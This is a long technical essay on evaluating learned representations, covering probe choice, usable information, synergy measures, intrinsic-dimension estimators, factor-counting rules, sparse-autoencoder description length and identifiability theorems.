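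Letting the probe fit curves doesn't help by itself. An additive probe fits a separate curve to each code and adds the results, h_2(Z_2) + h_3(Z_3). For any given value of Z_2, the average of Z_1 is that value times E[Z_3], which is zero, so the best curve is flat. The same is true for Z_3. An additive probe can therefore predict the cube of one code perfectly and still score 0 on the product of two. To do better, a probe needs an interaction term, which depends on both codes at once.

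Voltage is easier to predict because currents and resistances usually don't average zero. Let I = μ_I + i and R = μ_R + r, where i and r are independent with mean zero and variances σ_I² and σ_R². Multiplying out gives

V = μ_Iμ_R + μ_R i + μ_I r + ir.

The first term is constant, and a linear probe can fit the next two exactly. The last is a product of independent zero-mean variables, which a linear probe cannot fit at all. The three varying terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the linear probe's score (R² here, not the square of the resistance) is

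R² = (μ_R²σ_I² + μ_I²σ_R²) / (μ_R²σ_I² + μ_I²σ_R² + σ_I²σ_R²).

If both means are 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the score is 0.5/0.5625 = 0.89. With standard deviations of 0.1 it is 0.995, and with both means at zero it is 0. A product such as voltage in Ohm's law can therefore appear almost fully recovered or completely lost, depending on the range of the data. Standardising the factors to mean zero before multiplying them, as a benchmark designer might, produces the worst case, a score of 0.

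The exclusive-or is the discrete version. Let B_1 and B_2 be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let B_3 be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. B_3 has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning only B_1 leaves both values of B_3 equally likely, so I(B_1; B_3) = 0 bits, and likewise I(B_2; B_3) = 0 bits. The two flips together determine B_3, so I(B_1, B_2; B_3) = 1 bit.

The continuous product Z_1 = Z_2 Z_3 is slightly less extreme than the exclusive-or, where no statistic that compares two variables at a time can detect the relation. With the product, a Z_2 that is large in magnitude makes a large Z_1 more likely, though it doesn't indicate the sign of Z_1. If Z_2 and Z_3 are independent and standard normal, the squares of Z_1 and Z_2 have a correlation of 0.5.

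### How far the reported failure reaches

In their dropped-factor experiment, Joshi and colleagues included a case where one of the ten factors was a function of two others, z_k = g(z_i, z_j), so d_eff = 9. They drew 1,000 samples. Dropping z_k loses no information, so a good metric should stay at 1 with nine codes. They report that no metric detected the redundancy, because every metric behaved as it did for ten independent factors. R² fell as soon as the encoder dropped z_k, while MCC over matched pairs stayed at 1 whatever the encoder dropped. They call this a fundamental limitation of all metrics.

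The conclusion holds for MCC because its formula compares one code with one factor at a time. The R² probe, however, receives all nine codes. Suppose we also give a linear regression the squares and pairwise products of the codes. It then has 55 coefficients, for the 9 codes, 9 squares, 36 products and the constant. If g is a product and the data contain no noise, 55 samples are generally enough to find g exactly, and Joshi and colleagues trained their probes on 800. This probe would score 1.00 on z_k, raising the mean R² from 0.90 to 1.00. The failure therefore comes from the choice of probe and is not built into R².

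The preprint's descriptions of its probe conflict, so it is unclear which kind was used. The preprint also omits the formula for g and the means of the factors. The results suggest a linear probe. In another experiment, R² collapsed for an encoder whose codes included a smooth invertible function of every factor, which a flexible probe should be able to undo. A linear probe would also give a mean of 0.96 after dropping the cube and 0.90 after dropping a zero-mean product, and both numbers are consistent with the corresponding plots. If g had been voltage with the means and standard deviations above, a linear probe would have given 0.99, which is clearly distinguishable from 0.90.

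Some nonlinear probes could have failed too. Regression trees are grown one split at a time, and a first split on either factor of a zero-mean product does not reduce the expected error. Joshi and colleagues announced an evaluation suite in the abstract of the version published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in August 2026. Rerunning the experiment and reporting the regressor, the function g and the means would show whether such probes fail.

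A better probe does not fix DCI disentanglement. Suppose every factor has a total importance of 1, and the probe for z_k splits its importance equally between the codes for z_i and z_j. Each of those codes is then important for two factors, and disentanglement falls to 0.92. It would have stayed at 1 if z_k had been independent, so omitting z_k again scores lower when the omission loses no information.

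Adding products also takes much more computation as the number of codes grows. A sparse autoencoder with 16,000 codes has about 128 million pairs and about 680 billion triples. An evaluator who doesn't know which codes interact has to search among these combinations with far fewer labelled samples than there are combinations. A flexible enough probe with enough data will find any such relation, but an evaluator working with a wide dictionary may have neither such a probe nor enough data.

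### When the probe does the work

Stronger probes bring the opposite risk. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information. Such a probe could learn to predict voltage from current and resistance, but also from a photograph of the voltmeter. Its success shows that the information is present, which is enough to call an omission lossless. But the encoder may not have made the voltage explicit, which matters to anyone who wants to read it from a single code.

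Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word was randomly assigned one of 45 labels and kept it wherever it occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

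| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it can also memorise most of the random labels, so the gain may come from the probe alone. Comparing representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

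Critics have questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task would simply memorise the labels, and that the task is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74 percent on random labels. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about randomly chosen labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representation. A probe that needs many examples to learn the task then gets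 a worse score even if its final accuracy is high.

The control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, all 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

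None of these controls would detect a probe that computes the voltage itself. Suppose two codes represent current and resistance, and each of the 100 combinations of ten currents and ten resistances is assigned a random number. A quadratic probe on the two codes has only six coefficients, so it explains about 5 percent of the variance of the random numbers, but it explains all of the variance of the voltage. The probe is therefore highly selective, even though it does the multiplication itself and no code represents voltage. Control tasks don't detect this because they test for memorisation, which multiplying two numbers doesn't require.

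A more useful check for this case is to vary the probe's capacity. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of DCI, plots the probe's test loss against its capacity and derives a score called explicitness from the area under the curve. Explicitness is 1 if the weakest probe already reaches the lowest loss, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to its lowest value as capacity grows. If we treat linear, quadratic and cubic probes as three equally spaced capacities, explicitness is 0.94 for the voltage with a linear score of 0.89, and 0.50 for the zero-mean product. A different spacing would change both explicitness values. Informativeness is 1 for both, since it depends only on the best probe.

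### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the choice of probe into the definition of information. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor f takes x and returns a probability distribution for Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves:

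H_𝒱(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](y)].

(Strictly, it is an infimum, since the set may have no single best predictor.) Usable information, or 𝒱-information, is the improvement over predicting without x:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictors with normal errors of a suitable fixed variance, it is the linear R² times the variance of Y. A linear probe and an unlimited one therefore measure the same kind of quantity, but with different sets of allowed predictors.

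When B_3 is the exclusive-or of B_1 and B_2, the best logistic regression on B_1 and B_2 gives B_3 a probability of one half in every case, so the usable information is 0 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit. If the encoder adds a code for B_3, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Mutual information cannot rise in this way because, by the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase the information X contains about Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information for an observer with unlimited computing power but a great deal for everyone else. Likewise, leaving a factor out of a representation can preserve all the mutual information and still remove information that a linear probe could have used.

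### Measures of synergy

Synergy is information that several variables give only when taken together. Partial information decomposition tries to isolate it. For two sources X_1 and X_2 and a target Y, it splits the total as

I(X_1, X_2; Y) = shared + unique to X_1 + unique to X_2 + synergy.

I(X_1; Y) is the sum of the shared part and the part unique to X_1, and I(X_2; Y) breaks down in the same way. For the exclusive-or, both are zero, so if no part can be negative, the whole bit is synergy. The joint information I(X_1, X_2; Y) is the sum of all four parts, which gives three equations with four unknowns in general. The decomposition therefore also needs a definition of the shared part, and researchers have proposed several that give different answers. The number of parts also grows rapidly with the number of sources. The standard scheme has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 7,579 for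 five and about 3 × 10⁴¹ for nine.

Total correlation, a simpler measure, is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or have 1 bit of entropy each and a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their total correlation is 1 bit. But a fair coin flip, its copy and an unrelated flip also have a total correlation of 1 bit. Total correlation can therefore show that a list is redundant, but not whether one factor or several are responsible.

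O-information is designed to separate these cases. It is the total correlation minus a second quantity, which is the joint entropy minus the sum of the entropies that each variable keeps when all the others are known. For the exclusive-or, the total correlation is 1 bit and the second quantity is 2 bits, because any two of the variables determine the third, so the O-information is 1 − 2 = −1. For three copies of one flip, it is 2 − 1 = +1. O-information is negative when synergy dominates and positive when copying dominates. The two can cancel, so a list that contains both an exclusive-or and an unrelated set of three copies has an O-information of 0.

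All of these measures require entropies, which are hard to estimate. Sorting three continuous variables into ten bins each creates 1,000 cells, so 1,000 samples average one per cell, and ten variables create ten billion cells. Without bins, the total correlation is infinite when the other factors exactly determine a continuous one. Neural estimators of mutual information scale better, but Xu and colleagues note that one popular method's estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size (about 10 bits for a batch of 1,000), and that the variance of another's grows at least exponentially with the true value.

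An evaluator often doesn't need to measure synergy. Whether a factor can be dropped without losing information depends on how well the kept factors together predict it, regardless of how much of that prediction comes from synergy. Synergy measures are more useful afterwards, for explaining why a pairwise score missed a relation.

### Comparing probes on the input and on the codes

If labels exist for the factor in question, there is a more direct test. The evaluator trains one probe to predict the factor from the observation x and another to predict it from the codes ẑ, then compares their scores on held-out data. The encoder computes ẑ from x, so the codes cannot contain more information about the factor than x does. For the best possible probes,

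gap = R²(z_k from x) − R²(z_k from ẑ) ≥ 0,

and a positive gap means that the encoder has discarded something about z_k. Real probes are not the best possible, so the evaluator repeats the comparison with stronger ones. If the gap closes, the codes held the information in a form that the weaker probe could not use. A gap that survives stronger probes is evidence of loss.

The encoder that keeps only temperature and current can be applied to both the resistor circuit and the four unconnected devices. In both cases, x includes a voltmeter reading, so a linear probe on x predicts voltage perfectly. In the circuit, resistance is a linear function of temperature, so the earlier formula gives the linear score, again with means of 1 and standard deviations of 0.5.

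| Probe | Voltage from x | From the codes, circuit | From the codes, separate devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

MCC gave these two encoders identical scores. The comparison distinguishes them, and it doesn't require a list of the other factors.

With restricted probes, the gap can also be negative. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing can make existing information more usable, just as a model learns more easily from word embeddings than from raw counts of word sequences. This gain in usability can hide a loss of information. Suppose a factor is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, and x contains the second part in plain form but the first only in scrambled form. The encoder unscrambles the first part and drops the second. A linear probe scores 0.5 on both x and the codes, so the gap is zero even though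 the encoder has lost half of the factor's variance.

We can deal with this by adapting the method in *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures what a representation adds to a baseline. Here we use the codes as the baseline and measure what x adds. One probe receives the codes and a vector of zeros, and the other receives the codes and x. In the example they score 0.5 and 1.0, which reveals the loss. A positive difference can still mean only that x presents the same information in a form that is easier for the probe to use, so this version also needs stronger probes.

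Both versions work only if x contains the factor and the probe can extract it. If the probe on x scores 0.3, a small gap is weak evidence that the representation kept the factor. Correlation between factors can also shrink the gap. If the encoder drops one of two normally distributed factors with a correlation of 0.9, the gap is only 0.19. Collecting data in which the two factors vary separately would expose the loss. The result also holds only for the data tested, and a relation in that data may break when someone intervenes on one of the factors.

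False alarms about lost information often come from too few samples. A sparse autoencoder typically has many more codes than the activation vector has entries, so a probe on the codes has more coefficients to fit and may do worse than a probe on the activations for that reason alone. If the gap shrinks as the training set grows, the evaluator should not count it as loss. Formal guarantees help little at ordinary sample sizes. For linear predictors with inputs and outputs of length at most 1, the bound of Xu and colleagues at 1,000 samples and 90 percent confidence allows an error of about 1.0 in the estimate of usable information, even though usable information cannot exceed 0.5 in that setting. Repeating the comparison on fresh samples is a more practical way to estimate the error.

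A gap that remains with every available probe does not prove that the encoder lost information. An encoder that encrypted its input would discard nothing, yet every practical probe would fail on the codes. The exclusive-or of many codes can cause the same problem, because any subset missing one of them gives no information about the result.

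## Estimating how many factors there are

Comparing probes on the input and on the codes tests one factor at a time and requires labels for that factor. Without labels, an evaluator might still try to estimate the number of factors, because a representation with fewer codes than factors would be suspect. Several methods produce such estimates from unlabelled data, but they count different things (degrees of freedom, linear components, entries in a dictionary), and their estimates for the same data can differ by orders of magnitude.

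### Why the data cannot settle the count

Suppose one engineer describes the resistor circuit with two factors and predicts the readings with a function x = g_2(T, I). Another uses four factors, x = g_4(T, R, I, V). Let c be the function that works out the longer list from the shorter one using the two laws, c(T, I) = (T, R, I, V). Then

g_2(T, I) = g_4(c(T, I))

for every temperature and current, so the two descriptions predict the same readings with the same probabilities. The encoder computes its codes from the readings, so the codes cannot favour either description. More data would not help.

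The engineers do agree that the circuit has two degrees of freedom. The possible readings form a two-dimensional sheet inside the space of all conceivable readings, whichever list of factors an engineer prefers. (This relies on the codes being continuous. By interleaving the digits of T and I, one could pack both into a single number, but no continuous function can do this without sending different pairs to the same number.)

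The gap between the two counts is larger in video. Chen and colleagues count the variables in each frame of their simulated scenes. Over a clip of 100 frames, the height and velocity of a ball in free fall make 200 numbers, all determined by the initial height and velocity. An estimate of the degrees of freedom, d_eff in the circuit example, would at least not depend on how someone chose to list the variables.

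### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within it. Most estimators use the fact that the volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r_1, and its second nearest, r_2.

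If the data have constant density out to the second neighbour, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r_2. The chance that it lies within a smaller radius r_2/t is the ratio of the two volumes, (1/t)^d. The ratio μ = r_2/r_1 therefore satisfies

P(μ ≤ t) = 1 − t^(−d).

The density cancels out, so the method works even if some regions contain many more points than others. The median of μ is √2 (about 1.41) in two dimensions and only 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

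To estimate d, the evaluator computes μ for every point, sorts the values, and lets F be the fraction of points with a ratio no larger than a given μ. A plot of −log(1 − F) against log μ should be a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can ruin the fit. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed 20-dimensional distribution, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without that 10%. The trimmed estimate was 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled in three dimensions.

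The maximum-likelihood estimator uses k neighbours instead of two. If T_i(x) is the distance from x to its i-th neighbour, the estimate at x is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k(x)/T_i(x)) ]^(−1),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k − 1, and the evaluator then averages over the points. More neighbours give a steadier estimate, but the density has to be constant over a larger region.

With enough noiseless readings, either estimator should give about 2 for the resistor circuit. For the four unconnected devices, both would miss the dial, even though leaving it out loses information. Temperature, current and battery voltage vary continuously, but the dial has only eight positions. Turning it moves the data between eight separate three-dimensional sheets, so the intrinsic dimension is 3.

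### Noise, scale and sample size

Sensor noise adds dimensions to real data. Facco and colleagues discuss a molecule with N atoms, whose positions have 3N coordinates. With unlimited data, an estimator should return 3N, but the molecule can barely move in most of those directions, and a chemist wants to know how many allow substantial movement. The estimate therefore depends on the scale at which one examines the data.

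Subsampling controls the scale, since neighbours are farther apart when there are fewer points. One test used 50,000 points on a plane, with slight noise added in 20 directions. With subsamples of about 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2. With more points it rose, because neighbours were so close that noise accounted for much of the distance between them. An evaluator should look for such a plateau and be suspicious of a single estimate without one.

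Estimates from small samples may never reach the plateau. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 noisy points from spheres of one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, and gave an estimate of 18.7 for a circle, whose dimension is one. This can happen when the noise is much larger than the spacing between points. Around a circle of radius 1, 500 points are on average 0.013 apart. If the noise has standard deviation 0.05 in each of the 32 coordinates, it separates two points by about 0.05 × √64 = 0.4, some 30 times as much. Distances between nearest neighbours then depend almost entirely on the noise.

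At high dimensions, the estimates are instead too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both underestimate the true dimension, and that the gap widens as the true dimension grows. Papers often call their estimates lower bounds for this reason, but that is safe only if noise has not pushed the estimate up. An evaluator who doesn't know the noise level cannot rule this out.

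Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but make curvature a problem, because the estimators treat each neighbourhood as flat. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise-curvature dilemma. Some researchers respond by estimating whatever dimension describes the data at the chosen scale, which they call the "effective dimension". This is different from d_eff, which does not depend on a choice of scale. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) extended TwoNN to use ratios of distances to farther neighbours. Their estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale. However, there is little evidence at the sizes relevant to language models. The standard test shapes in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) have at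 most 70 dimensions, while activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

### Intrinsic dimension inside a network

Many papers have estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer of a network, but Schulte and Rügamer conclude that these estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. They point out that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, because nearly all the components of a network are Lipschitz. A Lipschitz map stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, so it cannot increase dimension. Yet the estimates typically rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones, which some researchers read as the network building up abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer found rising estimates in vision models and in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

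In the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. This pushes their ratios towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. The estimates also rose and fell with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect this spread.

Their theorem concerns dimension at infinitely small scales, so it does not rule out a real change at the scale of the data. For example, a ribbon of length 1 and width 0.001 has two dimensions, but it looks like a line when the data points are 0.01 apart. A layer that stretches the width a thousandfold makes the ribbon look two-dimensional without increasing its true dimension. A rising estimate could therefore show that a layer has amplified an existing factor, but not that it has created a new one.

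Under the strict definition, a language model's activations at any layer have dimension zero. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so the activations form a finite set of points. Any positive estimate describes the activations at some coarser scale, which the evaluator has to justify.

### Counting linear factors

Psychologists and economists have faced a similar question for much longer, usually with a linear model. Kornitzer (2025), in *Dimension of Sparse Factor Analysis Models*, sets it out as

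X = ΛY + ε, with Cov(X) = ΛΛᵀ + Ω,

where X holds p observed variables, Y holds a smaller number of independent factors with variance 1, the matrix Λ contains the loadings of variables on factors, and Ω is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. Each factor adds shared variance, which shows up in the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. These are the variances along its principal components, and they sum to p.

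Kaiser's rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, the variance of a single standardised variable. It fails on pure noise because some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance. With 20 unrelated variables and 200 samples, nearly half of the eigenvalues do, so the rule keeps nearly half of the components even though there are no factors.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many random data sets with the same number of variables and samples, ranks the eigenvalues of each by size, and keeps the real components, starting with the largest, for as long as each eigenvalue exceeds its random counterpart (the average or, more strictly, the 95th percentile). For large tables of noise with p variables and n samples, the largest eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(p/n))², or 1.73 in this example. A factor that loads 0.7 on four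 variables produces an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.47 and is kept. One that loads 0.3 on four variables produces only 1.27 and is missed. With 2,000 samples the noise limit falls to 1.21 and the weak factor becomes detectable, so the number of factors found can depend on the sample size.

Information criteria trade fit against the number of factors. The economists Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed several in 2002 for tables with N variables and T observations. One of them chooses the k that minimises

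ln V(k) + k × ((N + T)/(NT)) × ln(NT/(N + T)),

where V(k) is the mean squared residual after removing k principal components. As both N and T grow, the chosen k converges to the true number, provided that each factor affects a substantial share of the variables and keeps varying across the observations. Rare features in a language model break the second condition. For a million activation vectors with 768 entries, another component has to remove about 0.9 percent of the remaining variance to be worth its penalty. A feature active on one token in 100,000 supplies about 0.001 percent of the variance, even if it accounts for the whole activation vector on those tokens.

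Other criteria penalise each free parameter, but free parameters are hard to count when many loadings are zero. Kornitzer gives an example with three factors, six observed variables and 16 parameters. The set of covariance matrices this model can produce has only 15 dimensions, so a criterion that counts all 16 parameters penalises the model too heavily.

All these rules count linear components, which overstates the degrees of freedom when the data are curved. Points on a circle have one degree of freedom but two nonzero eigenvalues. In the circuit, voltage depends on the product of current and temperature, so the ammeter, voltmeter and thermometer readings have two degrees of freedom but three nonzero eigenvalues.

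### Extracting too few factors or too many

When the number of factors is uncertain, it matters whether overestimating or underestimating it does more harm. Suppose six variables measure two factors with a correlation of 0.3, three variables each, with equal loadings. Extracting only one component gives the sum of the two factors, which has a correlation of √(1.3/2) = 0.81 with each factor and does not isolate either one. Extracting a third component leaves the first two unchanged and adds one that mostly fits noise. Rotating the components afterwards can distort the first two as well, for instance by splitting a factor in two.

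Simulations support the same conclusion. James Wood, Douglas Tataryn and Richard Gorsuch reported in 1996 that extracting too few factors led to considerable error in the estimated factors, and that extracting too many usually did less harm to the true ones. This is a reason for caution in generalizing from the hand-written encoders of Joshi and colleagues, which leave the kept factors intact. An encoder trained with too few codes may instead blend factors, which would also affect the remaining codes.

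### More features than dimensions

When features are in superposition, the number of degrees of freedom does not determine the number of features. For example, three features might have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with exactly one active at a time. The activations then lie on three rays from the origin. Although there are three features, a nearest-neighbour estimator finds one dimension, because each ray is one-dimensional, and the covariance matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, because the rays span the plane.

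The same thing happens at a larger scale. Suppose a synthetic benchmark places 16,384 sparse features in 768 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, each with its own continuous strength.

| Data | Factors on the list | Intrinsic dimension | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle on a circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Resistor circuit, three meters | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Three rays in a plane | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 16,384 features, 20 active | 16,384 | 20 | at most 768 |

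The 16,384 features are not redundant in the way voltage is, because no feature is a function of the others and omitting one loses information. Their values also survive being compressed into 768 dimensions. If the directions are in general position, meaning any 768 are linearly independent, two different sets of 20 active strengths always produce different activation vectors, so x determines all 16,384 strengths. Recovering them in practice is harder because the directions are unknown and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, features that are active together interfere with one another.

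An estimator would be unlikely to return even 20, because it needs neighbouring points with the same active features, and there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 20 features out of 16,384. Unless a few combinations are very common, almost every point in a data set has its own combination. This is a reason to be cautious about results like the one in *Twins* (2026), where TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 15 for the 768-dimensional outputs of the image encoder SigLIP. The result suggests that the outputs occupy far fewer than 768 dimensions, but it does not mean that SigLIP represents 15 features.

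### Description length

Description length can in principle count the three rays correctly. Sending a point as two coordinates at 7 bits each takes 14 bits. With a dictionary of three directions, the sender names one direction (log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits) and gives its strength (7 bits), for a total of 8.6 bits. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies this idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), treating each SAE as a way to send a network's activations to someone else within a fixed error tolerance. The message contains the codes for each token and one copy of the decoder, which turns codes back into activations. Among SAEs that meet the tolerance, the best is the one with the shortest total message.

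If L_0 codes are active on a token, out of m in the dictionary, and each strength takes B bits, the codes for that token take at most about

L_0 (B + log₂ m) bits.

An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 codes, 65 of them active, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token, with 7 bits for each active code's value and 14.6 for its index. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits but avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active code, so it reduces the total only if it removes about three of the 65 active codes at the same error.

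Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which every possible text of 128 tokens has its own dictionary entry and only one code is active. They report that this requires 13,993 bits per token. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, and since 7 × 1,999 is 13,993, they seem to have multiplied where they should have added. The SAE still requires fewer bits, but by a much smaller margin.

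The margin disappears if the dictionary holds only the activations that occur in the data. For a billion tokens, naming an entry takes 30 bits, so each token takes 37 bits, far fewer than with the SAE. But the dictionary itself takes too many bits to send, because every entry has 768 numbers and is used once. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the bits needed to send the decoder as negligible for large data sets, which is reasonable at a fixed width but not when comparing widths. Once we include those bits, the best width depends on the amount of data. At 8 bits per number, a new direction takes 6,144 bits to send. If it saves 20 bits each time it is active, it has to be active more than 307 times to be worth adding. A larger data set contains more occurrences of rare features and so justifies a larger dictionary.

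Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths with the same reconstruction error on handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with many active codes learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones with few active codes learned nearly whole digits from the training set. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its codes resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Minimising only the number of active codes would have favoured the memorised digits.

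Even a perfect calculation of description length would not always return the number of generating factors. Suppose two yes-or-no factors, A and B, each occur 10 percent of the time. An SAE can have two codes, one for each factor, or three codes, for A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-code option always has fewer active codes on average. Encoding each code separately gives the following description lengths.

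| How often A and B occur together | Two codes | Three codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

Two factors generate the data in both rows, but in the second row the shorter description has three codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this as the desired behaviour, since they think a combination that occurs often enough should have its own code. An evaluator who minimizes description length therefore finds a convenient level of description for the data at hand, and that level can change when the correlations change.

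Another approach is to train one SAE and measure how much each code contributes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats a code's average absolute activation as the resources needed to include that feature. Dividing by the total gives each code a share, and the exponential of the entropy of the shares is an effective number of codes. Ten codes with equal shares count as 10. If one code has half the total and the other nine split the rest equally, they count as 6. A cruder method is to count the codes that are ever active. This measures how much of the dictionary is in use, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that matching active latents to the model's features takes further evaluation. Neither count includes a feature for which the SAE has no code.

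### What theorems prove when the number is unknown

Some identifiability theorems do not assume that the number of hidden variables is known. It is worth checking which number each one leaves open.

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) studies data of the form x = f(z) + noise, where z follows a mixture of normal distributions and f is piecewise affine. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is one such function. The function f must also be nearly one-to-one: each output in some region comes from only one input, and the outputs that come from infinitely many inputs form a negligible set. Under these conditions, the data determine the distribution of z up to an affine transformation. If the coordinates of z are also independent within each mixture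 component, and two components differ enough in their variances, only the order, scale and shift of the coordinates remain undetermined.

The theorem does not require knowing the number of mixture components. With a further condition, it recovers how many discrete variables lie behind the mixture and how many values each can take. But the dimension of z is fixed, because the definition of identifiability compares only models with the same number of continuous coordinates. That number cannot exceed the dimension of x, so the theorem does not cover 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Kivva and colleagues think identifiability is unlikely beyond that limit without stronger assumptions. For instance, if f ignores one coordinate of z, that coordinate can change in any way without affecting the data.

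The theorem requires the process that generated the data to be piecewise affine and the unobserved z to follow the assumed mixture. An evaluator can confirm from a trained decoder's architecture that the decoder is piecewise affine, but this doesn't show that the data came from such a process. Kivva and colleagues warn that the architectures used for estimation may not reflect realistic assumptions about the data. They trained a model on handwritten digits ten times and found MCCs of 0.69 to 0.94 between runs, depending on the variant of the metric and the activation function. This agreement is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't test whether the data meet the theory's assumptions.

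In *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026), "misspecified" means that an independence assumption fails, not that the number of factors is wrong. Earlier theorems divide x into three blocks and assume that the blocks are independent given z. In a chest X-ray, a patient's breathing affects many parts of the image at once, so the blocks remain dependent even given the disease. Li and colleagues prove that z is still recoverable up to an invertible transformation if this dependence is small enough, and bound the error when it is not. Their theorems do not cover a wrong N, because the true and estimated vectors both have N coordinates. The result also assumes that certain operators built from the distribution of x given z are invertible and that different values of z remain distinguishable. Nobody can verify these conditions,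 or measure the size of the dependence, on a trained network whose z is unknown.

Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, identify the number of hidden variables. They use data from one purely observational setting and from several experiments, each of which intervenes on a single hidden variable and cuts it off from its usual causes. The analyst sees the resulting distributions but does not know which variable each intervention changed. Some interventions may produce identical distributions, so counting the distributions does not give the number of variables.

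In this method, the analyst draws a graph for each experiment, joining two observed variables whenever they are statistically dependent. All the observed effects of one hidden variable depend on each other, so they form a clique, or fully connected group. The analyst compares cliques across the experiments to work out which groups of observed variables share a hidden cause, then counts the causes. Such a group can also arise without a single shared cause, but the theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

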